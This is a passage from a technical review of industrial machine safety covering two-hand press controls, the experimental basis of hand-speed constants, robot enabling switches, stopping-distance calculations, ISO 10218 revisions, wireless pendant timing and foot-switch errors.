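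ISSA's *Two-hand controls* (2020), a leaflet from the International Social Security Association, shows how the calculation worked before that change. It uses S = (K × T) + C, with K fixed at 1600 millimetres per second. C can be zero for shrouded buttons and must be at least 250 millimetres for unshrouded ones. With a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the formulas compare as follows:

| Basis | Calculation | Distance |
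|---|---|---|
| US rule | 63 in/s × 0.2 s | 0.32 m |
| 2020 leaflet, shrouded buttons | 1600 mm/s × 0.2 s | 0.32 m |
| 2020 leaflet, unshrouded buttons | 1600 mm/s × 0.2 s + 250 mm | 0.57 m |
| General formula of 2024, hand speed only | 2000 mm/s × 0.2 s | 0.40 m, plus allowances |

The American rule adds no distance for outstretched fingers, so an employer can comply with it and still have unshrouded buttons a quarter of a metre closer to the hazard than the 2020 leaflet permits.

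#### Keeping the distance valid

The calculation holds only while the brake performs as it did when measured. If the buttons are 0.40 metres from the tool, the formula allows a stopping time of up to 0.25 seconds at a hand speed of 1.6 metres per second. A brake that started at 0.20 seconds can wear past that limit without anyone noticing. Where operators feed a press by hand under a two-hand control, the American rule therefore requires a monitor that checks the brake on every stroke and blocks the next stroke if the buttons are no longer far enough from the tool.

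The buttons also have to stay in place. The American rule requires that only a supervisor or safety engineer be able to move them. ISSA allows portable controls if they stand firmly, cannot shift during use and have something to maintain the distance, such as a spacer ring around the stand. ISO 13855 excludes hand-held two-hand controls that somebody can carry closer to the hazard without tools. A tablet with two on-screen buttons has the same problem. Pressing both buttons may show that both hands are on the tablet, but not that they are far enough from the robot.

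### The origin of 1.6 metres per second

The hand speed comes from an experiment that the German researcher Löbl published in 1935. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications*, by Garnett, Davis and colleagues, describes it. Presses of the time had full-revolution clutches and mechanical levers, and some had two levers to occupy both hands. Nobody knew how far the levers should be from the hazard. Löbl had five men push the levers on a simulated press, let go and move a hand to a target plate. He timed the movement electrically and calculated the speed from an estimate of the length of the hand's path. The highest speed in 79 trials was 1.58 metres per second, which one man reached. This figure, rounded up to 1.6, was supposed to be the fastest that a human hand could move.

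The best result among five men is a poor estimate of a human maximum, since a sixth man might have been faster. Many standards bodies still adopted it as a constant. In the United States, the original press standard of 1971 banned operators from putting their hands in the die, the tooling that shapes the metal. Metalworking companies petitioned against the ban, and OSHA lifted it in 1973 after concluding that missing guards were a greater risk than after-reach. In 1974 OSHA added the distance formula, which uses the constant, to make up for some of the lost protection.

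### The 1983 test

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research agency, later examined the constant. For *Investigation of the after-reach hazard in two-hand controlled power press operations*, Pizatella, Etherton and colleagues (1983) built a simulated press without a moving ram. Eight male NIOSH employees aged 29 to 38 took part, none of whom had operated a power press before.

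Each man worked at a pace set by a light that flashed every five seconds. He took a wooden block from a tray, placed it in the die, pressed two buttons and removed the block. At random moments, a puff of air knocked the block out of place just as he pressed the buttons, and he had to reach in as quickly as possible to put it back. A timer ran from when he pressed the buttons until his fingers broke a light beam in front of the die. Each man did this 20 times with the buttons at waist height, 86 centimetres from the floor, and 20 times with them at 165 centimetres.

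The mean speed was 0.94 metres per second from the lower buttons (individual means ranged from 0.76 to 1.04) and 1.32 from the upper ones (1.08 to 1.66). The hand could move down almost directly to the die from the upper buttons, but it first had to rise over the edge of the press bed from the lower ones.

Both averages are below the constant of 1.6, but they include the time the man took to notice the displaced block and react, because the timer started when he pressed the buttons and not when his hand left them. Including that time is appropriate for a trip, where the stroke is already under way. With a held control, the machine begins to stop only when the hand leaves the button, after the reaction is over, so the constant may be less cautious than the averages suggest.

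Excluding reaction time could raise the average hand speeds considerably. A mean of 0.94 metres per second over the 55 centimetres from the lower buttons corresponds to about 0.59 seconds. If 0.2 seconds of that was reaction, the hand itself averaged about 1.4 metres per second. The same assumption raises the average from the upper buttons to about 1.9 metres per second, well above the constant. The 0.2 seconds is only an illustration, because Pizatella and colleagues did not measure reaction time separately.

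All eight men were faster from the upper buttons. If position made no difference, this would happen by chance only once in 256 times, so the effect is probably real for a setup like this one. One man's mean of 1.66 also shows that 1.6 is not a human maximum. The sample cannot show how many press operators exceed that constant, because the 320 measurements came from only eight people, with no women, nobody under 29 and nobody used to the work. The noise of the air valve may also have prompted the men to reach before they saw the block move.

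Pizatella and colleagues reasonably concluded from their data that a single speed may be too strict for some operators and too lax for others. They asked for tests on real operators.

### Tests with more people

NIOSH ran such a test a few years later with 60 machine operators, most of whom worked on presses. Each made four after-reaches from each button position. The main finding, according to Jensen and Stobbe, was that the 1.6-metre constant does not always protect 40 per cent of the operators, because they can reach faster than that.

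In this finding, an operator counts as unprotected if even one reach exceeded the constant. Jensen, in *Two-Hand Actuator Placement for Power Press Operation*, later analysed all 240 reaches from each position. Ninety-five per cent were slower than 2.14 metres per second from the upper buttons and 1.88 from the lower ones. By his figures, roughly one reach in ten was faster than 1.6 metres per second. Both results can be true because many people reach that fast only some of the time.

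A distance that protects operators in 95 per cent of reaches leaves them exposed in the other 5 per cent. That would be serious if operators reached in every day, but Jensen points out that nobody knows how often they do. The NIOSH researchers concluded that protecting every operator would require a hand-speed constant of 3.0 metres per second. Jensen argues that, at the resulting distance, operators would have to lean forward on every cycle, and some with short arms could not reach the die at all. ISHN's *How to prevent power press hand amputations*, a trade-press account of the NIOSH work, also warns that such long distances would make palm buttons practically useless. The constant in use is therefore a compromise between protection and production.

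A 1987 NIOSH bulletin on amputations at power presses identified young male operators as at greater risk. According to Garnett and colleagues, it advised employers to consider checking individual operators' hand speeds and using a more positive safeguard, such as a fixed barrier, for anyone who could move faster than the hand-speed constant.

Jensen and Stobbe's own experiment suggests that the formula has a deeper problem. Nine male engineering students reached from buttons at many distances, and the timer started when they released the left button. Average speed rose with distance, because a hand starts from rest and spends more of a long movement near its top speed. For buttons at waist height on a vertical surface, the fitted line was

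S = 1.022 + 1.275 × D

with S in metres per second and D in metres. Putting this into the condition D > S × T and solving for D gives

D > 1.022 T / (1 − 1.275 T)

For a stopping time of 0.2 seconds, the result is 0.27 metres, less than the 0.32 metres that the constant gives. For 0.4 seconds, it is 0.83 metres, more than the constant's 0.64 metres. A designer who makes up for a slow machine by moving the buttons further away also gives the hand more room to accelerate. Jensen and Stobbe warn against using their lines to predict speeds for operators in general, and the lines describe only the average of nine young men. But because the constant gives too short a distance at the longer stopping time, there is good reason to shorten the stopping time before increasing the distance.

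Garnett and colleagues tracked the hands of 60 students, half of them women, with motion-capture cameras. They estimate that 95 per cent of people aged 20 to 30 would keep their hand speed below 1.51 metres per second when reaching from waist-height buttons and below 2.83 from shoulder-height ones. The hand-speed constant therefore protects more than 95 per cent of them at the lower position but fewer than 10 per cent at the upper one. The recordings also showed that hands are faster from the upper button because they reach the target in one continuous movement, whereas from the lower button they move backwards, turn and then accelerate again.

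Men and women did not differ significantly, so a workshop should not assume that women need less distance. The students reached on a countdown towards a padded wooden frame and may have moved more boldly than someone facing a real press, which could make the measured speeds too high. However, Garnett and colleagues lowered the measured speeds by removing the fastest man at each position as an outlier. The one removed at the upper buttons had averaged 3.56 metres per second. Leaving these men out makes the data fit a normal curve better, but a safety distance has to protect the fastest people.

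| Study | Participants | Waist-height buttons | Shoulder-height buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizatella and colleagues | 8 NIOSH staff | mean 0.94 m/s | mean 1.32 m/s |
| Jensen, from NIOSH data | 60 machine operators | 95% of reaches below 1.88 m/s | 95% of reaches below 2.14 m/s |
| Jensen and Stobbe | 9 students | mean of each man's fastest reach 2.24 m/s | mean of each man's fastest reach 1.59 m/s |
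| Garnett and colleagues | 60 students | 95% of people below 1.51 m/s | 95% of people below 2.83 m/s |

Jensen and Stobbe's students were faster from the lower buttons, contrary to the other three sets of results. Jensen and Stobbe trusted the larger NIOSH sample more. The note to the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 describes the standard's approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience" and mentions none of this. The higher starting value of 2000 millimetres per second is closer to the measurements than the American constant, but still below the 95 per cent figures for shoulder-height buttons.

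### The cost of keeping both hands away

Operators of a two-hand control have to return both hands to the buttons for every part and keep them there while the tool closes. Several of the eight men in Pizatella and colleagues' study had tired arms and backs after a test session of about half an hour, and most found the upper buttons more tiring. Waist-height buttons are therefore less tiring, and in most of the experiments hands also took longer to reach the hazard from them.

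A presence-sensing device can replace the buttons. It puts a plane of light in front of the die and stops the press if a hand crosses it during the downstroke. With presence-sensing initiation, it also starts the press when the operator withdraws the hand.

A stamping plant near Cleveland obtained government permission to try presence-sensing initiation on working presses. *A case study of the occupational stress implications of working with two...* (Salvendy, Shodja and colleagues, 1983) covers six women there, aged 21 to 59, who had used both this method and two-hand buttons for at least six months. Each woman worked two days with each method, making the same parts. An ankle cuff measured blood pressure and heart rate every eight to ten minutes, and the women filled in a questionnaire on their tiredness at the end of each day.

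The researchers expected presence sensing to be less stressful, but they found no significant difference in blood pressure, heart rate or questionnaire answers. However, the women made on average 30 per cent more parts with presence sensing. Perhaps each part took less effort and the women worked faster as a result, which would hide any difference in strain measured over a whole day.

Six volunteers from one plant are too few to rule out a difference in stress, as Salvendy and colleagues acknowledge. The 30 per cent gain in output is large enough that it could motivate a worker on piece rates or a manager with a deadline. The plant had recorded no injuries on the five presses in the wider trial after more than five years, but serious injuries are too rare for five presses to show which method is safer.

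The American rule also uses a hand speed of 63 inches per second to set the distance for light curtains, a type of presence-sensing device. But Garnett and colleagues cite a simulated-press experiment by Katoh and colleagues in which both younger and older men exceeded that speed when using presence sensing. The rule forbids presence-sensing devices on presses with full-revolution clutches, because those presses could not stop in time, and allows the devices to start a press only under a separate set of conditions.

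Starting on withdrawal has a further weakness for a confirmation gate. The press starts whether the worker pulled a hand out because the part was ready, because it was crooked or because a colleague called. The light plane detects whether the opening is clear, which two buttons cannot do, but a clear opening is weak evidence that anybody wanted the machine to move. A designer could use presence sensing for the safety signal and still require a separate, deliberate start.

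### Several operators at one press

Two people may have to feed a large metal sheet into one press. Since a two-hand control protects only the person using it, the American rule requires a separate pair of buttons for each operator. The press starts only when everyone is pressing both of their buttons, and it stops if anyone removes a hand. After an interrupted stroke, all the operators have to release both buttons before the press can resume. With two-hand trips, as OSHA's *Two-Hand Trips* explains, each operator also needs a separate trip, but letting go doesn't stop the stroke. Each pair of buttons therefore has to be far enough from the hazard to protect its own user.

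ISO 13851 requires synchronous pressing only within each person's pair and not between people. If O₁ and O₂ are the outputs of two Type III controls, the press runs while

O₁ AND O₂ = 1

One operator can therefore push their two buttons within half a second of each other and hold them while the other finishes straightening the sheet. The press starts when the second operator pushes the last button. The first operator has agreed to the start but doesn't choose when it happens, so for that person the buttons work much like an enabling device.

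Sometimes one person runs a press that has stations for two. The American rule lets an employer switch each station's pair of buttons on or off together, under supervision, and the press must not run if every station is off. But the control system detects only which stations are on, not who is at the press. If a second worker comes back to steady the sheet while that station is still off, the first worker's two buttons will start the press while the second worker's hands are in the die.

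## Calculating whether a held control stops a robot in time

With a two-hand control, the designer calculates how far a hand can travel while the press stops. A worker teaching a robot already stands within its reach, so the designer instead calculates how far the arm can travel before it stops. This distance is measured from the start of a dangerous movement, so it includes how far the arm travels while the worker notices the movement and reacts, as well as how far it travels while stopping.

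### From danger to standstill

Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, divides the interval into perception, decision, hand movement, controller time and braking. The first three depend on the person, and the other two make up the stopping time. If the arm moves at a steady speed v until braking starts and then slows evenly, it travels

d = v × (t_h + t_c) + v × t_b / 2

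Here t_h is the human reaction time until the switch opens, t_c is the delay in the signal and the controller, and t_b is the braking time. A fault that speeds up the arm would add to this distance.

#### Noticing and deciding

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, put perception time at typically 50 to 200 milliseconds and use 300 milliseconds as an example for a barely visible movement. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, tested nine people in a laboratory and found that the robot travelled further before they responded if they had a demanding task, if the light was very dim, or if the movement began at the edge of their vision.

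The worker then has to decide whether the movement is dangerous. Helander and colleagues treat this as a problem in signal detection, where a person can miss a danger or stop a safe robot. In the standard form of that theory, the best threshold for stopping is

β = (1 − p)/p × (a + c)/(b + d)

where p is the share of movements that are dangerous. The sum a + c is the benefit of leaving a safe movement alone plus the cost of stopping it, and b + d is the cost of missing a dangerous movement plus the benefit of stopping it. If one movement in 100 is dangerous and the two sums are equal, β is 99. The worker should then stop the robot only when what they see is at least 99 times as likely to come from a dangerous movement as from a safe one.

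The harm from missing a danger should lower this threshold considerably. But Helander and colleagues point out that pressure to keep the line moving can raise it again, which leads to more misses. After a miss, t_h has no upper limit, so the distance formula no longer gives a usable distance.

#### Moving the hand

The most relevant measurement comes from a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues. According to Helander and Karwan's *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (1987), eleven people held down a pendant button to raise a robot arm, but the arm came towards them instead. They released the button an average of 0.53 seconds after the movement started, and the mean plus two standard deviations was 1.42 seconds. The shorter paper by Helander and colleagues describes the same people as pushing a stop button, so a designer who relies on these figures should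 check the original.

Helander and colleagues measured faster reactions in a pilot experiment in which nine men hit a palm button whenever an arm moving back and forth overshot its target. They reacted in about 400 milliseconds when the arm moved at 150 millimetres per second and 250 milliseconds when it moved at 450 millimetres per second. The men knew which fault to expect and had practised the response. The slowest person in the Nagaoka experiment, who did not know when the on-screen collision would come, needed 1.663 seconds.

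Laboratory times for startle and grip are shorter still. In *Early and Unintentional Release of Planned Motor Actions during Motor Cortical Preparation* (MacKinnon, Allen and colleagues, 2013), nine men held a rod with a small weight on it and let go when they heard a tone. When they could not predict the tone, the muscles that open the hand became active after 185 milliseconds on average. A very loud noise before the tone often made them drop the weight against their instructions, although some men did this consistently and others rarely.

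The 185 milliseconds is best treated as a lower limit on the time needed to release a switch. The measurement ends when the muscle becomes active, before the fingers move. The men also had nothing to do except wait to let go, and the loud noise triggered a movement they had already prepared, which a worker concentrating on a weld point may not have done.

Grip reflexes are even less relevant, because they respond to changes the fingers can feel, and a pendant feels the same in the hand when the robot goes wrong. *Grip force control under sudden change of friction* (Willemet, Roël and colleagues, 2024) allows about 100 milliseconds for these reflexes when a held object suddenly becomes heavier or more slippery.

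It is also uncertain whether a slow robot startles people at all. In *Effects of Robot Arm Design and Movement Speed During Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), 56 people worked beside a virtual robot, and their ratings of surprise and fear rose with its speed. At reduced speed, a worker may be more likely to respond deliberately than by reflex, which would make the longer response times more suitable for the calculation.

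#### Signal, controller and brakes

A robot's stopping time and stopping distance depend on its model, speed and load, so no general range is safe to use. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* plots both against arm speed for several payloads, up to the robot's maximum. The new edition of ISO 10218-1 includes a mandatory annex on measuring them (ISO, 2025). A designer should use the values for the heaviest load and the fastest permitted movement, and check whether they include the delay of the switch and the safety controller.

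| Part of the interval | Figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50–200 ms, about 300 ms if barely visible | Model values from Helander and colleagues |
| Signal to muscle activity | 185 ms | Prepared men waiting to let go (MacKinnon and colleagues) |
| Start of robot movement to release of button | 0.53 s on average; 1.42 s at two standard deviations above it | Eleven people with a pendant (Helander and Karwan) |
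| Signal and controller delay | Measure for each system | Include any radio or network link |
| Braking | Maker's data or measurement | Depends on speed and load |

A designer should not add the first three rows together, because the third row already covers everything up to the moment the button opens.

### Why an enabling switch needs a slow robot

Suppose 0.4 seconds pass before braking starts. At 250 millimetres per second, the usual limit in manual mode, the arm moves 0.10 metres in that time. At 1.5 metres per second it moves 0.60 metres, which is roughly the length of an adult's arm. Longer reaction times give the following distances, with no allowance for the controller:

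| Time before braking starts | 140 mm/s | 250 mm/s | 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 s | 0.06 m | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
| 0.53 s | 0.07 m | 0.13 m | 0.80 m |
| 1.42 s | 0.20 m | 0.36 m | 2.13 m |

Braking widens the gap in stopping distance between slow and fast robots. With a steady deceleration A, the braking distance from speed v is v²/(2A), so a robot that moves six times as fast needs 36 times the distance to brake. At an assumed deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the arm's braking distance is about 6 millimetres from 250 millimetres per second and 225 millimetres from 1.5 metres per second. Including the distance travelled during a 0.4-second delay before braking, the totals are about 0.11 and 0.83 metres.

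The formula also gives the maximum speed for a known clearance. If the arm is 0.30 metres from the worker, the controller delay is 0.1 seconds and the deceleration is the same, the arm could move at about 445 millimetres per second with the average reaction time of 0.53 seconds. With a reaction time of 1.42 seconds, the limit falls to about 195 millimetres per second. Designing for the average would leave many workers unprotected. In this example, even 250 millimetres per second is too fast for workers who react more slowly.

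#### Where the 250-millimetre limit came from

An older edition of ISO 10218, quoted in ABB's *Product Manual*, defines reduced speed as one that gives people enough time to withdraw or to stop the robot. This is a sensible aim, but the limit of 25 centimetres per second has little experimental support. Helander and colleagues call it "clearly arbitrary". According to Helander and Karwan, members of an American robot standards committee and of the American group that advised ISO recognised this too.

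Other bodies chose lower speeds at the time. The American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories proposed about 15 centimetres per second. Japanese guidance recommended 14, based on Sugimoto's experiment. In 1.42 seconds, an arm at 14 centimetres per second travels about 20 centimetres, and the researchers assumed that a worker's face would be 20 to 30 centimetres away. At the closer distance, the arm has almost no room left to brake, and eleven people are too few to show what the slowest workers need. Beauchamp recommended 17 centimetres per second for work near robots without dead-man switches.

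Lower speed also has disadvantages. In the pilot experiment by Helander and colleagues, people took longer to notice a slow overshoot, so cutting the speed from 25 to 15 centimetres per second shortened the robot's travel by only about 1.5 centimetres. People may also stand closer to a slow robot. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment by Nagamachi in which students chose the closest position they thought safe. The median distance was 19.5 centimetres when the arm moved at 46 centimetres per second, but only 1.3 centimetres when it moved at 14 centimetres per second.

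Dividing those distances by the speeds gives the students about 0.42 seconds before contact with the fast arm and 0.09 seconds with the slow one. A designer cannot expect anyone to release a switch in 0.09 seconds. Helander and Karwan warn that students in a laboratory may take risks they would avoid at work. Even so, a designer should not assume workers will keep the distance used in the calculation.

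#### What changed in 2025

The new edition of ISO 10218 keeps 250 millimetres per second as the maximum for reduced speed. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reproduces part of a table of safety functions from Part 2, which covers complete robot applications. In that table, reduced speed is mandatory, and its limit is set for each application, up to that maximum. An integrator who calculates 195 millimetres per second for a cramped cell can therefore set that as the limit.

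The larger change concerns how reliably the robot keeps to the speed limit. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with the controls manufacturer's staff before the standard was published, says that Class II robots need safe speed monitoring in manual reduced-speed mode. A safety function must check the actual speed, so that a fault in the motion program cannot turn a slow movement into a fast one unnoticed. IBF Solutions gives performance level d as the default for reduced speed.

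Class II covers most industrial robots. *Changes to ISO 10218* (Taczała, 2025) lists the limits for the new Class I as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. According to IBF Solutions, the control functions of Class I robots usually need only performance level b.

Manual operation at higher speed is still possible. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists requirements for both reduced-speed and high-speed manual modes, although it uses the standard's former title and may repeat older text. Doosan Robotics' *Manual Mode* gives a limit of 250 mm/s, with separately configured limits for when a person guides the arm by hand. Anyone who uses the 250 mm/s figure for a confirmation gate should check which movements the robot's limit covers.

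IBF Solutions reports that both parts of the standard became harmonised under the EU Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can presume its robot meets the legal requirements they cover.

### Releasing a switch or reaching for an emergency stop

A NIOSH experiment measured almost exactly how much more time an emergency stop takes than a held control. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), twelve men aged 21 to 30 held down a touch pad on a dummy pendant while they watched an industrial robot repeat a task. When the robot made an erratic movement, they let go of the pad and pressed an emergency stop button on the same pendant.

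The timer started when each man released the pad and stopped when he pressed the button. A held control would have opened when the timer started, so the measured time is the extra delay from reaching for the button. It excludes the time he took to notice the fault.

Collins tested ten button positions and two button diameters, and each person tried every combination three times. Average reach times ranged from 0.110 seconds for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a half-inch button on the left side. Buttons on the front were faster to reach because the hand did not have to change direction. During such a reach, the robot moves 28 to 42 millimetres at 250 millimetres per second, or 17 to 25 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second.

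This is a small penalty at reduced speed, but the conditions were favourable. The men had practised twenty stops, expected frequent faults and stood behind a plywood barrier, with the button always within a few centimetres of the hand. For longer reaches, Helander and colleagues use Fitts' law, which relates movement time to the distance D and the size S of the target:

T = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

The constant I is about 70 to 120 milliseconds, so the time T to reach a button 2.5 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres away is between 0.25 and 0.44 seconds. In that time the robot moves up to 0.11 metres at reduced speed and up to 0.66 metres at 1.5 metres per second. If the button is on the far side of the cell, the worker also has to walk there.

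A held control therefore saves between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds if the worker reacts. It does not shorten the time the worker spends noticing and deciding, which is usually the longer part of the reaction.

### What happens after the switch opens

IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 uses the motors to slow the machine under control and removes power once it has stopped.
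- Category 2 also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on.

In a Category 0 stop, a robot arm relies on its mechanical brakes and may leave its programmed path. A Category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path, but only if the drives still work. The safety controller should therefore cut the power after a fixed time, even if the arm has not stopped. Either category can give the shorter stopping distance, so the designer has to measure the distance for the category that the enabling switch triggers.

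After a Category 2 stop, the motors could move the arm again at any moment. Anyone standing next to it depends on another safety function that monitors the standstill and removes power if the arm moves. An emergency stop must be Category 0 or 1. But removing power is not always safe, because some robots fall or drop their load without it.

#### Performance levels and circuit categories

ISO 13849-1 also uses the word "category", but for the structure of a safety circuit. In a Category 3 circuit, a single fault must not cause the loss of the safety function, and the system must detect that fault where reasonably practicable. At performance level d, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour is at least one in ten million but less than one in a million.

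The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required performance level d with Category 3 for a robot's safety functions. IBF Solutions reports that the new edition has largely dropped this rule and assigns each function a default level. The enabling function defaults to level d and the emergency stop to only level c. A designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment.

Category 3 is no longer the only permitted structure either. KEBA describes an alternative with a limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and Taczała gives the same figure after publication. At that rate, a device running continuously would fail dangerously about once in 258 years, and a manufacturer with 1,000 of them should expect about four dangerous failures a year. KEBA asks whether this will lead to robots with single-channel safety circuits. For an enabling switch, IDEC still describes level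 d with Category 3 as the normal requirement.

#### Following a welded contact

One fault shows why two channels are used. Suppose a current surge welds contact A of an enabling switch while the worker is holding it. The single-channel circuit uses only contact A. The two-channel circuit also has contact B, compares the two contacts, and gives permission only when both are closed.

| Event | A | B | Single channel | Two channels with comparison |
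|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker holds the switch | 1 | 1 | Robot may move | Robot may move |
| A welds shut | 1 | 1 | Robot may move | Robot may move |
| Worker lets go | 1 | 0 | Robot may still move | Robot stops and the controller registers a fault |
| Worker presses again | 1 | 1 | Robot may move | Permission stays off until repair |

In the single-channel circuit, nobody discovers the weld until the worker lets go in an emergency and the arm keeps moving. Squeezing hard might still break the weld if the switch has direct opening action, but a worker who has just let go is unlikely to try that.

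Even without the comparison, a second contact would stop the robot after the first had welded. But the switch would seem to work normally, so nobody would notice the fault, and stopping the robot would then depend on contact B alone. Suppose each contact has a 1 per cent chance of welding in a year, independently of the other. After ten years, the probability of failure is about 10 per cent for a single contact and about 0.9 per cent for both contacts of an unmonitored pair. With the comparison, both contacts would have to weld between one release and the next for the switch to fail to stop the robot.

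That calculation fails if one cause disables both contacts. The same surge could weld both shut, or a crushed pendant cable could connect the two signal wires. Safety controllers commonly send different test pulses down the two wires, so a pulse on the wrong wire reveals the short circuit. The relay that cuts power to the motors can also weld shut, so it needs a second relay in series and a check that both have opened before the next start.

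### Wireless pendants and network links

A wired enabling switch removes permission when its cable breaks, and a wireless one has to do the same when its connection is lost. It therefore can't rely on sending one message when the worker presses the switch and another when the worker lets go, because the robot would keep its permission indefinitely if the second message went missing.

The pendant has to confirm repeatedly that the worker is still holding the switch, and a safety controller on the robot's side of the link has to stop the robot if valid confirmations cease. When the signal returns, the robot should stay stopped until the worker has let go of the switch, pressed it again and given a new motion command.

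The permitted gap between confirmations adds to the stopping distance. If the controller waits 100 milliseconds for a confirmation before stopping the arm, the arm can travel 25 millimetres further at 250 millimetres per second and 150 millimetres further at 1.5 metres per second. A shorter wait reduces this distance but causes more unnecessary stops. Suppose the pendant sends a message every 20 milliseconds and the link loses 1 per cent of them at random. With a limit of 40 milliseconds, or two missing messages, the robot would stop unnecessarily about every three minutes. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, or five missing messages, it would do so about once in six years. Real radio interference comes in bursts, so the designer has to test the link where people will use it.

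Late messages are more dangerous than missing ones. If a network delays each message by 300 milliseconds, the controller keeps receiving confirmations for 300 milliseconds after the worker lets go. If the link then fails and the controller waits another 100 milliseconds, the total delay is 400 milliseconds, during which the robot can move 0.10 metres at reduced speed or 0.60 metres at 1.5 metres per second.

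The controller can prevent this by measuring the age of each confirmation. For example, it can send the pendant a new random number every 20 milliseconds and accept a reply only if it contains a number sent within the last 100 milliseconds. Permission then ends at most 100 milliseconds after the worker lets go, however slow the network is. The random number also stops anyone from replaying an old confirmation, provided the pendant authenticates its replies. Taczała lists encrypted and authenticated communication among the possible cybersecurity measures under the new standard.

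A person who watches the robot through a camera reacts even later because the picture is delayed, and the controller cannot remove that delay in this way. In the earlier example, with 0.30 metres of clearance and a reaction time of 1.42 seconds, a picture delay of 0.3 seconds lowers the maximum speed from about 195 to about 163 millimetres per second.

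## Preventing accidental, habitual and defeated input

The stopping calculations assume that a closed switch means a person is choosing to hold it. This can be wrong even when every contact and cable works. In accidental actuation, a person presses or keeps pressing a control without meaning to, for example by leaning on it. In habitual actuation, a person makes the usual movement without deciding whether the machine should move this time. In deliberate defeat, a person uses tape, a wedge or a wire to supply the input.

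The controller receives the same signal from accidental, habitual and defeated input, so a designer has to deal with them through the shape of the control, the timing it requires and the work that people do with it.

### Habit in the foot-switch experiment

A foot switch starts a press without occupying either hand, so it does not keep the operator's hands out of the tool. *Machine-cycling errors with foot switches in repetitive tasks* (Trump and Etherton, 1986) describes how habit can then cause an injury. An operator working at 30 strokes a minute presses the switch every two seconds. One second before the next switch press is due, the operator notices a piece of scrap in the tool and reaches for it, which takes 1.5 seconds in all. If the operator presses the switch at the usual time out of habit, the machine starts while the hand is still inside.

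To measure such errors safely, they built a simulated press for NIOSH whose ram gave way when it met a hand. Sixty-four machine operators from one company, with six months to 36 years of experience, stamped strips of card for 170 minutes and earned a bonus for speed. At 14 random moments, an obstruction appeared in the tool, and the operator had to push it aside before the next stroke. Pressing the switch first counted as a damage error and cost the operator part of the bonus.

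Each operator worked under one of 16 combinations of four variables:

- the hand task, which was to stamp one end of the strip or to turn it round and stamp both;
- posture, either sitting or standing;
- the force needed to work the pedal, either 27 or 64 newtons;
- the feel of the pedal, whose resistance rose either smoothly or with a distinct step shortly before the switch closed.

The operators cleared the obstruction in time on about 65 per cent of occasions and made 310 damage errors. The ram closed on a finger or hand 16 times, about once every 12 hours of work. These cases were too few to analyse statistically, so Trump and Etherton analysed the damage errors.

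Working speed predicted these errors better than any of the four variables. It accounted for 57 per cent of the variation between operators, while years of experience added nothing. Nobody who averaged fewer than 17.5 strokes a minute made a damage error. One of the fitted models was

ln(errors) = −2.52 − 0.05 T + 0.17 R

where R is the number of strokes per minute and T stands for the hand task. Each extra stroke per minute raises the predicted number of errors by about 19 per cent, and five extra strokes more than double it. Operators who stamped both ends made more errors than those who stamped one (189 against 121), but the hand task made no significant difference once the model took account of speed.

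All the operators faced the same number of obstructions, so the fast ones did not have more chances to make a mistake, but they did have less time between presses: 3.4 seconds at 17.5 strokes a minute, and 2.5 seconds at 24.3, the average for the two-ended task. Some of the errors may therefore have come from noticing the obstruction too late rather than from pressing automatically. The operators also chose their own pace, and careless people may have worked faster. Trump and Etherton say that the threshold of 17.5 probably does not apply to every such job. Designers should not treat it as a safe rate for confirmations, but the experiment is a good reason to suspect any confirmation that people have to give every few seconds.

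The stiffer pedal did not reduce errors, which matters because a stiffer button is an obvious remedy for unwanted presses. Operators made 170 errors with the stiff pedal and 140 with the light one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but it is contrary to what Trump and Etherton had expected. These operators had already pressed against the same resistance thousands of times that day. A stiff pedal may still prevent somebody from starting a machine by brushing against it, which the experiment did not test. The step in resistance also made no clear difference, although it acted over only a few millimetres.

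Trump and Etherton suggest that the force needed to press a pedal could vary at random, so that the movement never becomes ingrained. They add that this might distract or annoy operators enough to cause other errors. Their more practical proposals are to clear scrap more reliably, to replace the foot switch with a hand control, and to use several dies so that the operator loads more work between strokes.

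### A foot that never leaves the pedal

The pedal of a modern foot switch is about 4 centimetres above the floor, and a walking person's toe rises to about 5, so people can easily step on the pedal by mistake. Manufacturers have responded with covers, side shields, latches and gates. Barnett (2009) argues in *Foot Controls* that these additions encourage a different accident. When getting a foot into the control takes effort, operators leave the foot there between strokes, resting on the pedal or just above it. A sneeze, a slip or a long reach forward can then start the machine.

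Barnett measured how awkward 12 foot-operated controls were to use. Male engineering students started with both feet on the floor and made as many strokes as they could in 30 seconds, withdrawing the foot after each stroke. Thirty-nine students tested most of the controls, and smaller groups tested two of them. The averages ranged from about 48 strokes with the easiest control to 17 with the hardest, which had a sprung flap that the user had to drag down with the sole of the shoe. When the experimenters taped the flap open, the rate almost tripled.

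The measurements support only part of the argument. The seven fastest controls, which include all those with side shields but no latch or gate, did not differ significantly in speed, so the test does not show that side shields make a control much slower. Barnett inferred from the stroke rates that workers would be tempted to rest a foot on the pedal, but did not watch anyone at work. The claim that this habit is the most common cause of accidental starts on power presses comes without accident figures. Still, a worker who has to make thousands of strokes would plausibly avoid repeating an awkward movement.

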